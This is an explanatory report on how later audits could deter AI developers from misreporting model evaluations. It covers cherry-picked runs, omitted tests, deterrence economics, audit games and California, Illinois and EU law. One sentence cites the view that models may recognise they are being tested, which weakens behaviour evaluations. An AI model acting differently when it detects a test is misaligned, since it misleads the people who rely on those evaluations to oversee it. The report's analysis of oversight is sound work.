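# Later audits as a deterrent to misreported AI evaluations

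## What is a later audit, and what counts as misreporting an evaluation?

AI developers mostly test their own models and publish the results themselves, usually on the day of release. A later audit is an examination of past releases, and of the reports and records behind them, by someone outside the team that wrote the reports. It can uncover a wrong result and lead the developer to correct it. It may also deter misreporting, because a developer that expects an outsider to go through its files next year has a reason to report accurately now. Deterrence is harder to observe than the errors auditors find, because misreporting that never happened leaves no record.

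### How a developer tests a model and reports the result

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into computer systems. Its staff take a snapshot (a saved copy of the model from some point in training), assemble a hundred practice tasks, and decide which tools the model may use and how long it may work. A program, a person or a second AI model then grades the attempts. If the model solves 61 tasks, the score is 61%. A second run might give 59% or 64%, because a model's output is partly random. The staff also make choices at nearly every step, and most of those choices can change the score.

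The results go into a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model. *Model report* and *model card* mean much the same thing. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), developers publish these documents partly to build public trust and partly so that outsiders can scrutinize their methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, on subjects from biological weapons to child safety. The two models share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore had to decide which of the two to run for each test, and it notes the choice throughout the card.

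A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, Anthropic produces one every three to six months. Its own specialists assess the risks and draft the text, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version has significant redactions, meaning the company has removed information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic must also arrange an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. In other cases, the company says it will work toward outside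 review.

At release, then, the reader has little more than the developer's word. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, all the scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) came from OpenAI and nobody had independently reproduced them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) pointed out. This is normal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. For 96.5% of results, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. In 180 pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

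More detail about settings would help, but it would not show whether the developer left something out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether negative findings were "softened or withheld". Even a well-disposed reader has to make an assumption about omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

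### Why a developer might shade the numbers

Developers have reason to overstate a model's abilities in some documents and understate them in others. Overstating helps in a launch announcement, because high scores on coding or reasoning attract customers and investors. In a risk report, a high score can commit the developer to demanding safeguards. Anthropic's policy ties such safeguards to capability thresholds. Once its models can automate AI research, for instance, the company is to log all its critical development activity and complete ambitious security projects. A developer close to such a threshold gains by finding that the model has not crossed it.

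OpenAI had both motives when it launched Astra. It advertised a score of 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark where the previous model had scored 7.8%. It also reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework, and it restricted the deployed version. According to The Next Web, reaching that level had already led OpenAI to slow the release. OpenAI published this result along with the flattering ones, so a motive to misreport doesn't prove misreporting. An auditor can still use these motives to decide what to check. Capability claims need checking for inflation, and claims of low risk need checking for tests that the model could fail too easily, for example because staff put little effort into drawing out its best performance (*elicitation*). In 2025 AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* made that complaint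 about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added that outsiders could not tell how bad the problem was.

### The forms of misreporting

A developer misreports an evaluation when it publishes a result or conclusion that its own evidence does not support, whether through falsehood, selection or omission. Misreporting is judged against the evidence the developer had in its files rather than the truth about the model, so a developer can misreport and still turn out to be right by luck.

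The crudest form of misreporting is inventing a score. For example, a model solves 61 of 100 hacking tasks but the developer reports 75 in the system card, or the developer reports a score for a test that nobody ran. This requires a deliberate lie, and the records directly contradict it.

Reporting only the best of several runs is more tempting, because every number involved is genuine. Suppose a model's true average is 61 and its runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that about two runs in three land between 59 and 63. The developer does ten runs and publishes the highest. The chance that all ten fall below a given score is the chance that one does, raised to the tenth power. For that to equal one half, a single run must have a 93.3% chance of falling below the score, which puts the score 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A typical best-of-ten is therefore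 about 3 points too high. The exact average excess is 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, so the developer publishes about 64 for a model that deserves 61. The excess would average 1.1 points with two runs and 5 points with a hundred.

This is worse because the developer had a much better figure available, the average of the same ten runs, which has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. An outsider who reruns the test once will probably get a lower score but can't conclude much, since the gap between two honest single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A list of all the runs would show whether the developer had published the best one, which is one reason record-keeping matters so much to later audits. A developer can also select a run to lower the score. If costly safeguards apply at a score of 60, publishing the worst of the ten runs turns 61 into about 58 and takes the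 model below the threshold.

A developer can also test one version and release another. It might run the hacking test on a model with its safety filters on, report that the model refused nearly everything, and then sell access without the filters. The best-known example is Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, where the version on a public leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Testing a different version is harmless if the developer discloses it. Anthropic, for example, states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

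A developer can also misreport an evaluation by leaving out a bad result with no sign that anything is missing. For example, it might run four hacking tests, find that the model does alarmingly well on one, and include only the other three in the card. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested but only 0.35 for describing their access and resources. Not every gap is misreporting, though. Developers have decent reasons to withhold some things, such as details that would help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic's policy promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

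The most disputed form of misreporting will be drawing a conclusion stronger than the evidence supports. A clear example would be a developer announcing that a model cannot hack because it failed a short test with poor tools. Real cases are less clear. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR found that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It gave little weight to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. But METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had come in since the model's release. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues more broadly that tests of whether models behave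 as intended are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them seem, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. How much evidence a conclusion needs is a matter of expert judgment, and experts can disagree about it without accusing anyone of dishonesty. An auditor could therefore prove far more easily that a developer hid a test run than that it overstated a conclusion.

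Finally, a developer may leave a known error uncorrected. For example, an engineer might find a month after release that the grading program counted some failures as successes. The true score is 54, but the card still shows 61.

### Honest mistakes

Until that engineer's discovery, the developer's error was an honest mistake. The developer had published what it believed its evidence showed, not knowing that a bug had corrupted the evidence. Once the developer knows about the bug and has had reasonable time to fix the card, keeping the old figure is misreporting.

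Honest mistakes are common in documents of this size. Sixteen days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had given the alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low" where the body of the card had "very low". The error had made the company's product look more dangerous than its staff believed. On the same day, Anthropic corrected its description of one benchmark, which had mentioned a grading change that the published runs did not yet include. OpenAI (2026) likewise added a dated note to the Astra card when it updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it put results on the new versions in an appendix. Dated notes like these let a later auditor see what the developer changed and when.

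In a more serious mistake, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both logging and Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons content for traffic from its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security readers, reports that Anthropic then retroactively revised its rating of the risk. The earlier rating was wrong, but on this account the people who wrote it did not know about the gap. The threat of an audit could not have deterred them from misstating something they had not noticed, and could only have made them check more carefully.

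A mistake and a misreport can look identical from outside. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", which on its own is a slip. If an auditor found ten slips in a developer's reports and all ten favoured the company, chance would be a poor explanation, because ten errors that were equally likely to fall either way would all favour the company only about once in a thousand times. But even a lopsided pattern can have an innocent cause, since people look harder for errors in results they dislike. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, an older article on how companies skew their model reports, cautions that an exaggerated claim need not be deliberate deception, because it is difficult to know how well a model performs.

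### Audits before and after release

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors can do this work before or after a release, and the timing changes what they can achieve. METR does both. Its June 2026 progress report lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of risk assessments that companies had already made.

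Outside testers who work before release can still affect it. If they find something alarming, the developer can add safeguards or wait. But they work against a launch date, perhaps before the system card has its final wording, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. A later auditor can compare the finished text with the run logs, and also knows things nobody knew at launch, as METR did when it published its review in May of a report from February. By then, however, customers have been using the model for months. Once a report is published, an audit can only detect and correct misreporting in it. The audit can deter misreporting in that report only if the developer expected to be audited when writing it.

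This makes it hard to tell from the number of misstatements found whether audits are deterring misreporting. Suppose developers publish 100 reports in a year, of which 20 contain a misstatement. Auditors examine a random half of the reports and catch 60% of the misstatements in them, so they find about 6. The next year they find 3. Perhaps the audits deterred developers, who misstated only 10 reports. But auditors would also find 3 if 20 reports were still misstated and they had examined only a quarter of the total, or if developers had learned to hide misstatements and the detection rate had dropped to 30%. Even a real fall in misstatements might come from better testing software that prevents honest errors. The count can also rise when deterrence is working. If auditors examine twice as many reports and developers respond by misstating 15 instead of 20, the auditors will find about 9 misstatements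 instead of 6.

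## When does the threat of a later audit make misreporting unprofitable?

Economists usually analyse deterrence by comparing what someone gains from breaking a rule with what they expect to lose. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the average benefit, weighting each outcome by its probability) exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, people can become offenders because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even if their motives don't. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it applies easily to a developer deciding what to put in a system card.

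### Building the condition

An offender earns Y from the offence and has a probability p of being convicted, which brings a punishment with a money value of F. The expected utility is therefore p·U(Y − F) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U converts money into utility. For a risk-neutral offender, for whom a 10% chance of losing $10 million is as bad as losing $1 million for certain, this simplifies to Y − pF. The offence is then profitable on average if Y is larger than pF.

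Let G be a developer's gain from misreporting rather than reporting honestly, such as extra sales, cheaper investment or savings on safeguards. The developer loses something only if an auditor examines this particular report, which has probability a, and the audit finds the misstatement, which has probability d. The developer then suffers a sanction S, which includes lost business and trust as well as any statutory fine. The expected loss is therefore a·d·S.

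A company gains from misreporting at launch but is sanctioned T years later, and most companies care less about a distant loss than an immediate one. Let δ be the value today of a dollar a year from now. If δ = 0.9, a loss of $100 next year counts as $90 today. A loss in T years is multiplied by δ^T, so the expected loss from misreporting shrinks to δ^T·a·d·S.

Honest developers can lose too, because an auditor may wrongly conclude that an accurate report is misstated. If this happens in a fraction f of audits of honest reports, the developer's two options are worth:

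- honest report: −δ^T·a·f·S
- misstated report: G − δ^T·a·d·S

Honesty is at least as profitable when

**δ^T · a · (d − f) · S ≥ G.**

The false accusation rate is subtracted from the detection rate because only the difference between the two gives the developer a reason to be honest. Suppose an audit condemns 40% of misstated reports and 40% of honest ones. The developer would expect the same loss from the audit whatever it published, so it would do better to misreport and take G, however large the fine. Becker's model leaves out false convictions, although he says in a note to the essay that one could add the costs of arrests and trials that end without conviction.

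This also means that a tougher auditor can deter less. Suppose an auditor lowers its standard of proof, so that d rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while f rises from 0.05 to 0.2. It catches more misstatements, but the gap between d and f shrinks from 0.35 to 0.30, so a developer has less reason to be honest.

All the quantities in the condition are the developer's own estimates when it writes the report, so a weak audit might deter misreporting for a while if the developer believes it is strong.

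### Two invented cases

This example uses invented figures to show how the parts combine. Suppose misreporting would gain a developer $20 million and δ is 0.9. In a weak audit regime, auditors examine half of all reports three years after publication and find 40% of the misstatements in them, with a 5% false accusation rate. The multiplier is 0.9³ × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.05), or about 0.128, so each dollar of sanction offsets less than 13 cents of gain and S must reach about $157 million. In a strong regime, auditors examine every report after one year and find 80% of misstatements, with the same false accusation rate. The multiplier rises to 0.9 × 1 × (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.675, and a sanction of about $30 million is enough.

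| Regime | a | d | f | T | Sanction needed | Expected cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 3 years | $157 million | $2.9 million |
| Weak, no false accusations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 years | $137 million | $0 |
| Weak, many false accusations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 years | $274 million | $20 million |
| Strong | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 year | $30 million | $1.3 million |

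The strong regime needs a sanction 5.3 times smaller. Auditing every report instead of half accounts for a factor of 2, and the better accuracy for a factor of about 2.1. Cutting the delay from three years to one accounts for a factor of only 1.2, but would matter much more for a company that discounted the future more steeply.

The last column shows that when f is 0.2, a sanction big enough to deter misreporting also costs each honest developer $20 million on average, as much as a developer would have gained by misreporting. Developers who face that cost have good reason to publish as little as possible.

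A check before release needs a smaller sanction than a later audit, because a developer that fails it never collects the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives the condition for this arrangement, using a trader who proposes deals and a risk manager who can audit the trader's claims before approving them. Suppose a developer would gain $20 million from a misstatement and there is a 20% chance of detection, ignoring delay and false accusations. Deterring the misstatement takes a sanction of $80 million if the check comes before release and $100 million if it comes after. With an 80% chance of detection, the figures are $5 million and $25 million. The difference always equals the gain, G, so it is a larger share of the sanction when detection is more likely.

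Their condition also includes the cost of producing the false claim. Forging a complete, consistent set of run logs takes far more work than changing one number in a table, so a duty to keep detailed records reduces the net gain from lying even before anyone audits them. Bańka and Chudziak tested the arrangement on AI agents running on GPT-4.1 and concluded that random audits deter deception even when the temptation is high. But the risk manager in their experiment approved few bad deals at any audit intensity, so it's hard to tell how much of the good behaviour the audits produced.

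### Rare audits with enormous penalties

In the deterrence condition, doubling the sanction offsets halving the audit probability. Audits cost money and fines don't, so if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to push the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the punishment to compensate, as Becker shows. Under the strong regime, auditing one report in a hundred would deter as well as auditing all of them if the sanction rose to about $3 billion.

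People with judicial experience have long thought that the probability of punishment deters crime more than its size does, and Becker cites two studies of seven American felonies that mostly agreed. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like risk. Nobody has measured whether AI developers do, but a company that has staked everything on its next model may well be more willing to gamble than a regulator would assume. If so, more frequent audits would deter it better than bigger fines.

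Becker also suggests that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. An auditor might likewise hesitate to make a finding that would cost a company $3 billion, especially over a matter of judgment such as whether the evidence supported a conclusion. Then d would fall as S rose, which would cancel part of the added deterrence.

A sanction can't take more than a company has, so a developer with only $100 million to lose is deterred no more by a $157 million sanction than by a $100 million one. Under the weak regime, audits could deter it from misreporting only if it stood to gain less than 0.128 × $100 million, or about $12.8 million, whatever fine the law set. Under the strong regime, the limit is $67.5 million. For poorer companies, then, only better, faster or more frequent audits can add any deterrence. These companies may also have the most to gain from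 misreporting. If a start-up will close next month unless an impressive score brings in new investors, then G is the company's survival, and the sanction would take away something it was about to lose anyway. Large developers could pay almost any fine, but a fixed sum may be small compared with the revenue from a successful launch.

### Why developers may not believe the threat

So far we have assumed that the auditor examines a fixed share of reports, but a real auditor decides whether each audit is worth the expense. If the threat works, all the reports are honest and audits find nothing, so the auditor is tempted to save money by skipping them. Developers can foresee this, so they have less reason to report honestly.

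Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose that an audit costs $1 million, that catching a misstatement is worth $10 million to the auditor, and that d is 0.4. If a share q of reports is misstated, the average audit brings in 0.4 × q × $10 million, which covers its cost only when q is above 25%. Below that, the auditor would rather not audit, but without audits developers start misreporting again. In the only equilibrium, a quarter of reports are misstated and the auditor examines just enough reports to make lying and telling the truth equally profitable for developers. With the weak regime's other figures and a $157 million sanction, that means examining half of all reports.

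If the sanction doubles to $314 million, the auditor can keep developers indifferent by examining only a quarter of reports, but the share of misstated reports stays at 25% because it depends entirely on the auditor's own costs and rewards. Lowering that share requires making audits cheaper or more accurate, or making the auditor care more about what it finds. Doubling d to 0.8, for example, cuts the share to 12.5%. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde applied this approach to income tax in 1986, with a model in which the tax authority decides whom to audit only after receiving the returns.

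*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of machine unlearning that use imperfect tests. In machine unlearning, a company removes the influence of someone's personal data from a trained model after a deletion request. Thorough removal makes the model worse, so the company has an incentive to remove too little. The auditor can run any number of tests, and each one is more likely to catch a removal that falls far short than one that is nearly adequate.

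With a fine 20 times the cost of a test, their formulas imply that the auditor runs no tests if the company's sloppiness is 0.05 or less, on a scale where zero means complete removal. At 0.1, the auditor runs about seven tests and has a 50% chance of catching the company. At 1, three tests give a 95% chance. In equilibrium, the company never complies fully but stays just sloppy enough for auditing to be worthwhile. Something similar probably holds for evaluations, where an invented score would be much easier to prove than the selection of a favourable run that adds 3 points. A later audit could therefore stop crude misstatements without deterring small ones.

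Larger fines also have diminishing returns in the model's simulations. Compliance improves sharply as the fine rises from a very low level, but hardly at all once the fine exceeds about twice the cost of a test.

The obvious remedy for the commitment problem is to take the decision away from the auditor. A law could require a fixed number of audits each year, or a funder could pay for several years of audits in advance, with a public lottery to choose the reports. Even audits that found nothing would have been needed to make the threat credible. Lin and colleagues find that an auditor always achieves its own goals better if it announces its testing plan before the company acts, but compliance doesn't always improve. An auditor that cares enough about fine revenue and saved costs commits to fewer tests, and the company does a worse job of deletion than under secret audits. If the auditor cares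 mostly about compliance, announcing the plan improves deletion. Because commitment helps the auditor pursue whatever goals it has, it matters who pays the auditor and for what.

### Fixed and adaptive audit plans

A regulator that does commit to a plan can either fix its audit rates in advance or adjust them after seeing the reports, for example by auditing more heavily in a year when surprisingly many developers claim that their models are low-risk. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that, under certain assumptions, the adaptive plan has no advantage over the fixed one.

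In the model, many applicants each know their true type and claim a type, which may be false, and better claims earn larger payments. The motivating example is welfare applicants who might understate their savings. The auditor announces its policy, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. A fixed plan can still audit some claims more heavily than others, and in the simulations the best plans mostly skip the least rewarding claims and audit the most rewarding ones most heavily. For AI evaluations, this would mean concentrating audits on the claims that benefit a developer most, such as a result just below the threshold for expensive safeguards.

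In one example with two types, a low type receives 1 if it reports truthfully. If it claims to be high, it receives 2, minus a penalty of 4 if audited. Lying is therefore worth 2 − 4p on average, where p is the audit probability, and is more profitable than honesty whenever p is below one quarter. Raising the audit probability from 24% to 26% takes the share of low types that lie from all to none. Real developers differ from one another, so the change would be more gradual, but an audit programme that is slightly too small could still deter much less misreporting than its budget suggests.

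Adaptive plans don't help because an applicant cares only about the audit probability it ends up facing, and a fixed set of probabilities can support any pattern of claims that an adaptive plan leads to. The proof requires that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments as claims become more ambitious, and that each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern of claims. The second requirement fails for leading AI developers because there are only a handful of them. One company's report could change the auditor's whole plan, and the company would know it. Das and colleagues also assume that audits detect every lie and never produce a false accusation, and they list small numbers of agents and unreliable audits among the open problems. I'd be wary of treating the theorem as advice for AI regulators, but it does remove one reason to think that a simple published schedule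 must be inferior.

Their result on limited budgets may be more useful. If everyone exaggerates, the auditor has to spread its audits over more high claims, so each liar is less likely to be caught. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 50 of them truly high types, with the payments and penalty above. Fifteen audits are enough to sustain honesty, since auditing 15 of 50 high claims is a rate of 30%. But if all 100 applicants claim to be high, the rate drops to 15% and lying becomes profitable. With a budget of 15 audits, honesty and widespread lying are therefore both stable. To rule out widespread lying, the auditor must be able to run more than 25 audits, even though it would need fewer if everyone were honest. It is therefore worth having a reserve to draw on when suspicious claims multiply, even if it normally goes unspent.

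### The people who write the report

Employees write system cards, and an employee's gains and losses can differ greatly from the company's. Suppose a manager will earn a $500,000 bonus from a successful launch and would lose $2 million in future earnings if an auditor established misreporting. The manager has an 80% chance each year of staying with the company, and so a 51% chance of staying for three years. If we assume that leaving ends the risk, the manager's expected loss under the weak regime is 0.128 × 0.51 × $2 million, or about $130,000. A $157 million sanction would be just enough to deter the company, but the manager would still expect a large net gain from misreporting.

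Holding back the bonus until after the audit does little by itself when audits are weak. If the auditor examines half of reports and finds 40% of the misstatements in them, it would catch one misstatement in five, and the manager would still collect the bonus four times out of five. Penalties that still apply after people change jobs would do more, as would naming the people responsible for a report, which Anthropic's approval rule for risk reports partly does.

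A developer that stands to lose $157 million also has a reason to check its own staff's work, and it can do so within days and with full access to the files. Much of a later audit's deterrent effect might come from these internal checks. But the checks depend on senior managers, who may prefer not to ask if they suspect that a flattering score is wrong.

Self-deception is harder to fit into the theory. An engineer might discard nine runs out of ten because each seemed flawed, and sincerely believe that the remaining one is the fair result. As far as the engineer can tell, the report is honest and the only risk is a false accusation. The engineer therefore sees no difference between d and f, and a larger sanction gives no reason to change the reported number. A later audit could still help if the prospect of it made the engineer re-examine the discarded runs, but whether it would is a psychological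 question.

### What expecting a review does to judgment

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation of having to justify one's views or actions to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the many experiments on accountability to find out when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that he thought most forms of accountability don't improve judgment and only a rather narrow form does.

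An earlier experiment shows that the effect of accountability depends heavily on the circumstances. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and a nuclear freeze. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half wrote them down afterwards. Trained coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, with higher scores for recognising several sides of an issue and connecting them.

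Among people who wrote their thoughts first, expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05. They seemed to be anticipating objections and criticising their own position in advance. Among people who had already committed themselves, the same expectation lowered the score from 1.64 to 1.39, and they spent their effort on reasons why they were right. People who knew their audience's politics and hadn't yet committed themselves moved their stated opinions towards the audience's.

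These differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking about politics isn't the same as accurate reporting of test results. The participants also expected a conversation shortly afterwards with no penalty, rather than an audit in three years. Still, the experiment suggests that the prospect of an audit will help most while staff are choosing tests and deciding which runs count, before anyone has a headline score to defend. A developer could therefore have staff write down a test's weaknesses before they see the results.

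Auditors need to announce that they will come, or the threat won't be credible. But given the finding about known audiences, staff who also know exactly what the auditors like to see may write for them instead of thinking harder. A sensible compromise is to publish the number of audits and the rules for judging a report, but not which reports will be audited or what the auditors will ask. Employees also have other audiences to please. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, found that accountable managers sometimes favoured information acceptable to their own constituency over the most accurate information. An evaluation team that answers daily to the people launching the product may worry more about them than about an auditor it has never met.

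In *Do the Right Thing*, staff in research and account service tended to favour their supervisors' quantitative style, while creative staff favoured empathy and personal judgment.

Deterrence also depends on what the auditors judge. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes between answering for how one reached a decision and answering for how it turned out. In laboratory studies, people who answer for their process tend to search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and cling less to failing investments. For AI evaluations, the deterrence condition gives another reason to judge the process. Judging a risk report by whether the model later caused harm would weaken the incentive to be honest, because auditors would condemn some careful developers who were unlucky, raising f, and clear some dishonest ones who were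 lucky, lowering d.

Patil and colleagues warn, however, that the laboratory results may make process reviews look more effective than they are. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their reviewers would approve of, so they had to find an approach they could broadly defend. Employees in real organisations often know the approved procedure and can follow it without asking whether it works. A developer might keep perfect records of a test that was far too easy. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a forecasting study, found that people held accountable for both process and outcomes forecast more accurately than those held accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those held accountable for outcomes alone. An auditor could similarly use later events, such as a model doing something its developer had reported it couldn't do, to choose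 which reports to examine, while still judging each report on the evidence the developer had at the time.

Once a report is out, the people who wrote it are like the participants who had already committed themselves. Tetlock told Government Executive that when people have to answer for something they can't undo, most of their effort goes into "generating reasons why you're right and your critics are wrong". This is a particular danger when a developer discovers an honest mistake after publication. On the weak regime's figures, a developer that finds an error a month after release should correct it if the correction costs less than about $20 million. But staff who have spent that month defending the score may persuade themselves that there is no error. Auditors can make it easier to admit mistakes by imposing little or no sanction when a developer corrects them promptly and openly, and reserving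 the full sanction for mistakes it knew about and didn't correct.

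## Who may audit past reports, and what are the penalties?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires an outside party to check an AI developer's past evaluation reports. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Until then, a developer that has misreported a result mainly risks action by California's attorney general, the European Commission and its own investors. All of them can review old reports, but none does so on a schedule, so a developer can't easily estimate the audit probability in the deterrence condition.

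### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", defined as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, regardless of capability. Large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

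Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

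*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

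Good faith alone doesn't protect a developer. If an engineer sincerely discarded nine test runs and reported only the flattering one, the attorney general could still argue that no reasonable engineer would have done so. The word "misleading" should also cover a card that reports three tests and omits a fourth with alarming results. It is less clear whether the law covers an uncorrected error. If a developer learns a month after release that its grading program was faulty, its original statement was still honest, and the law bans making a false statement but includes no explicit duty to correct an earlier one.

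The ban also excludes much of what this report counts as misreporting. SB 53 does not cover an inflated score on a coding benchmark, for example, because the score has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The law applies mainly to developers that make their models look safer than they are.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty, for large developers only, of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer also breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk, but this section sets no fine for that. The section also doesn't specify whether ten false claims in one system card count as ten violations or one.

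California has no inspector who routinely examines old system cards. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the office is not required to audit those summaries. The attorney general therefore depends on incidents, complaints and employees who come forward to learn of misreporting.

SB 53 requires developers to keep very little for a later auditor. If a developer redacts something from a published document, it must keep the redacted information for five years. But a developer that left a bad result out of the document from the start hasn't redacted anything, so this rule doesn't require it to keep the run logs. The state may also have only a year to sue, because the penalty section sets no deadline and California's general deadline for the state to sue for a statutory penalty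 is one year. If courts apply that deadline, the attorney general could find proof of a misstatement in a five-year-old file and be unable to collect a fine under SB 53.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators changed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception.

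### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in March 2026, it closely resembles the California law. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it doesn't require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists a higher maximum penalty for repeat offenders in New York, $3 million compared with $1 million in California.

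Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It can also insist that the auditor read documents on its premises without copying them or taking notes, which would slow down comparing hundreds of test runs with a published table.

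The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. Lawyers disagree about which parts of the law the audit covers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on safety frameworks, while Latham & Watkins apply it to the whole law. Neither reading requires the auditor to rerun tests or check each published score. The auditor would find a misstated result if, for example, the framework promised four hacking tests and the auditor asked to see all four. The duty to follow a framework does not start until 2028, so the first audits may not cover anything a developer published before then.

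Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. This duty covers the audit report but not necessarily the logs behind a system card. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer decides what to redact, so the officials who can impose a penalty may see less than the auditor did.

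Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and again only the attorney general can sue. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that failing to hire an auditor is one of the violations. A developer with something serious to hide could therefore skip its first audit and risk a fine of up to $1 million, although skipping it would attract attention. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. If developers do, the law could improve their reports before any official audit.

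### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives a regulator much broader powers to review past reports. Its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and keep technical documentation that includes the results. The Commission's AI Office can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the information isn't enough, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

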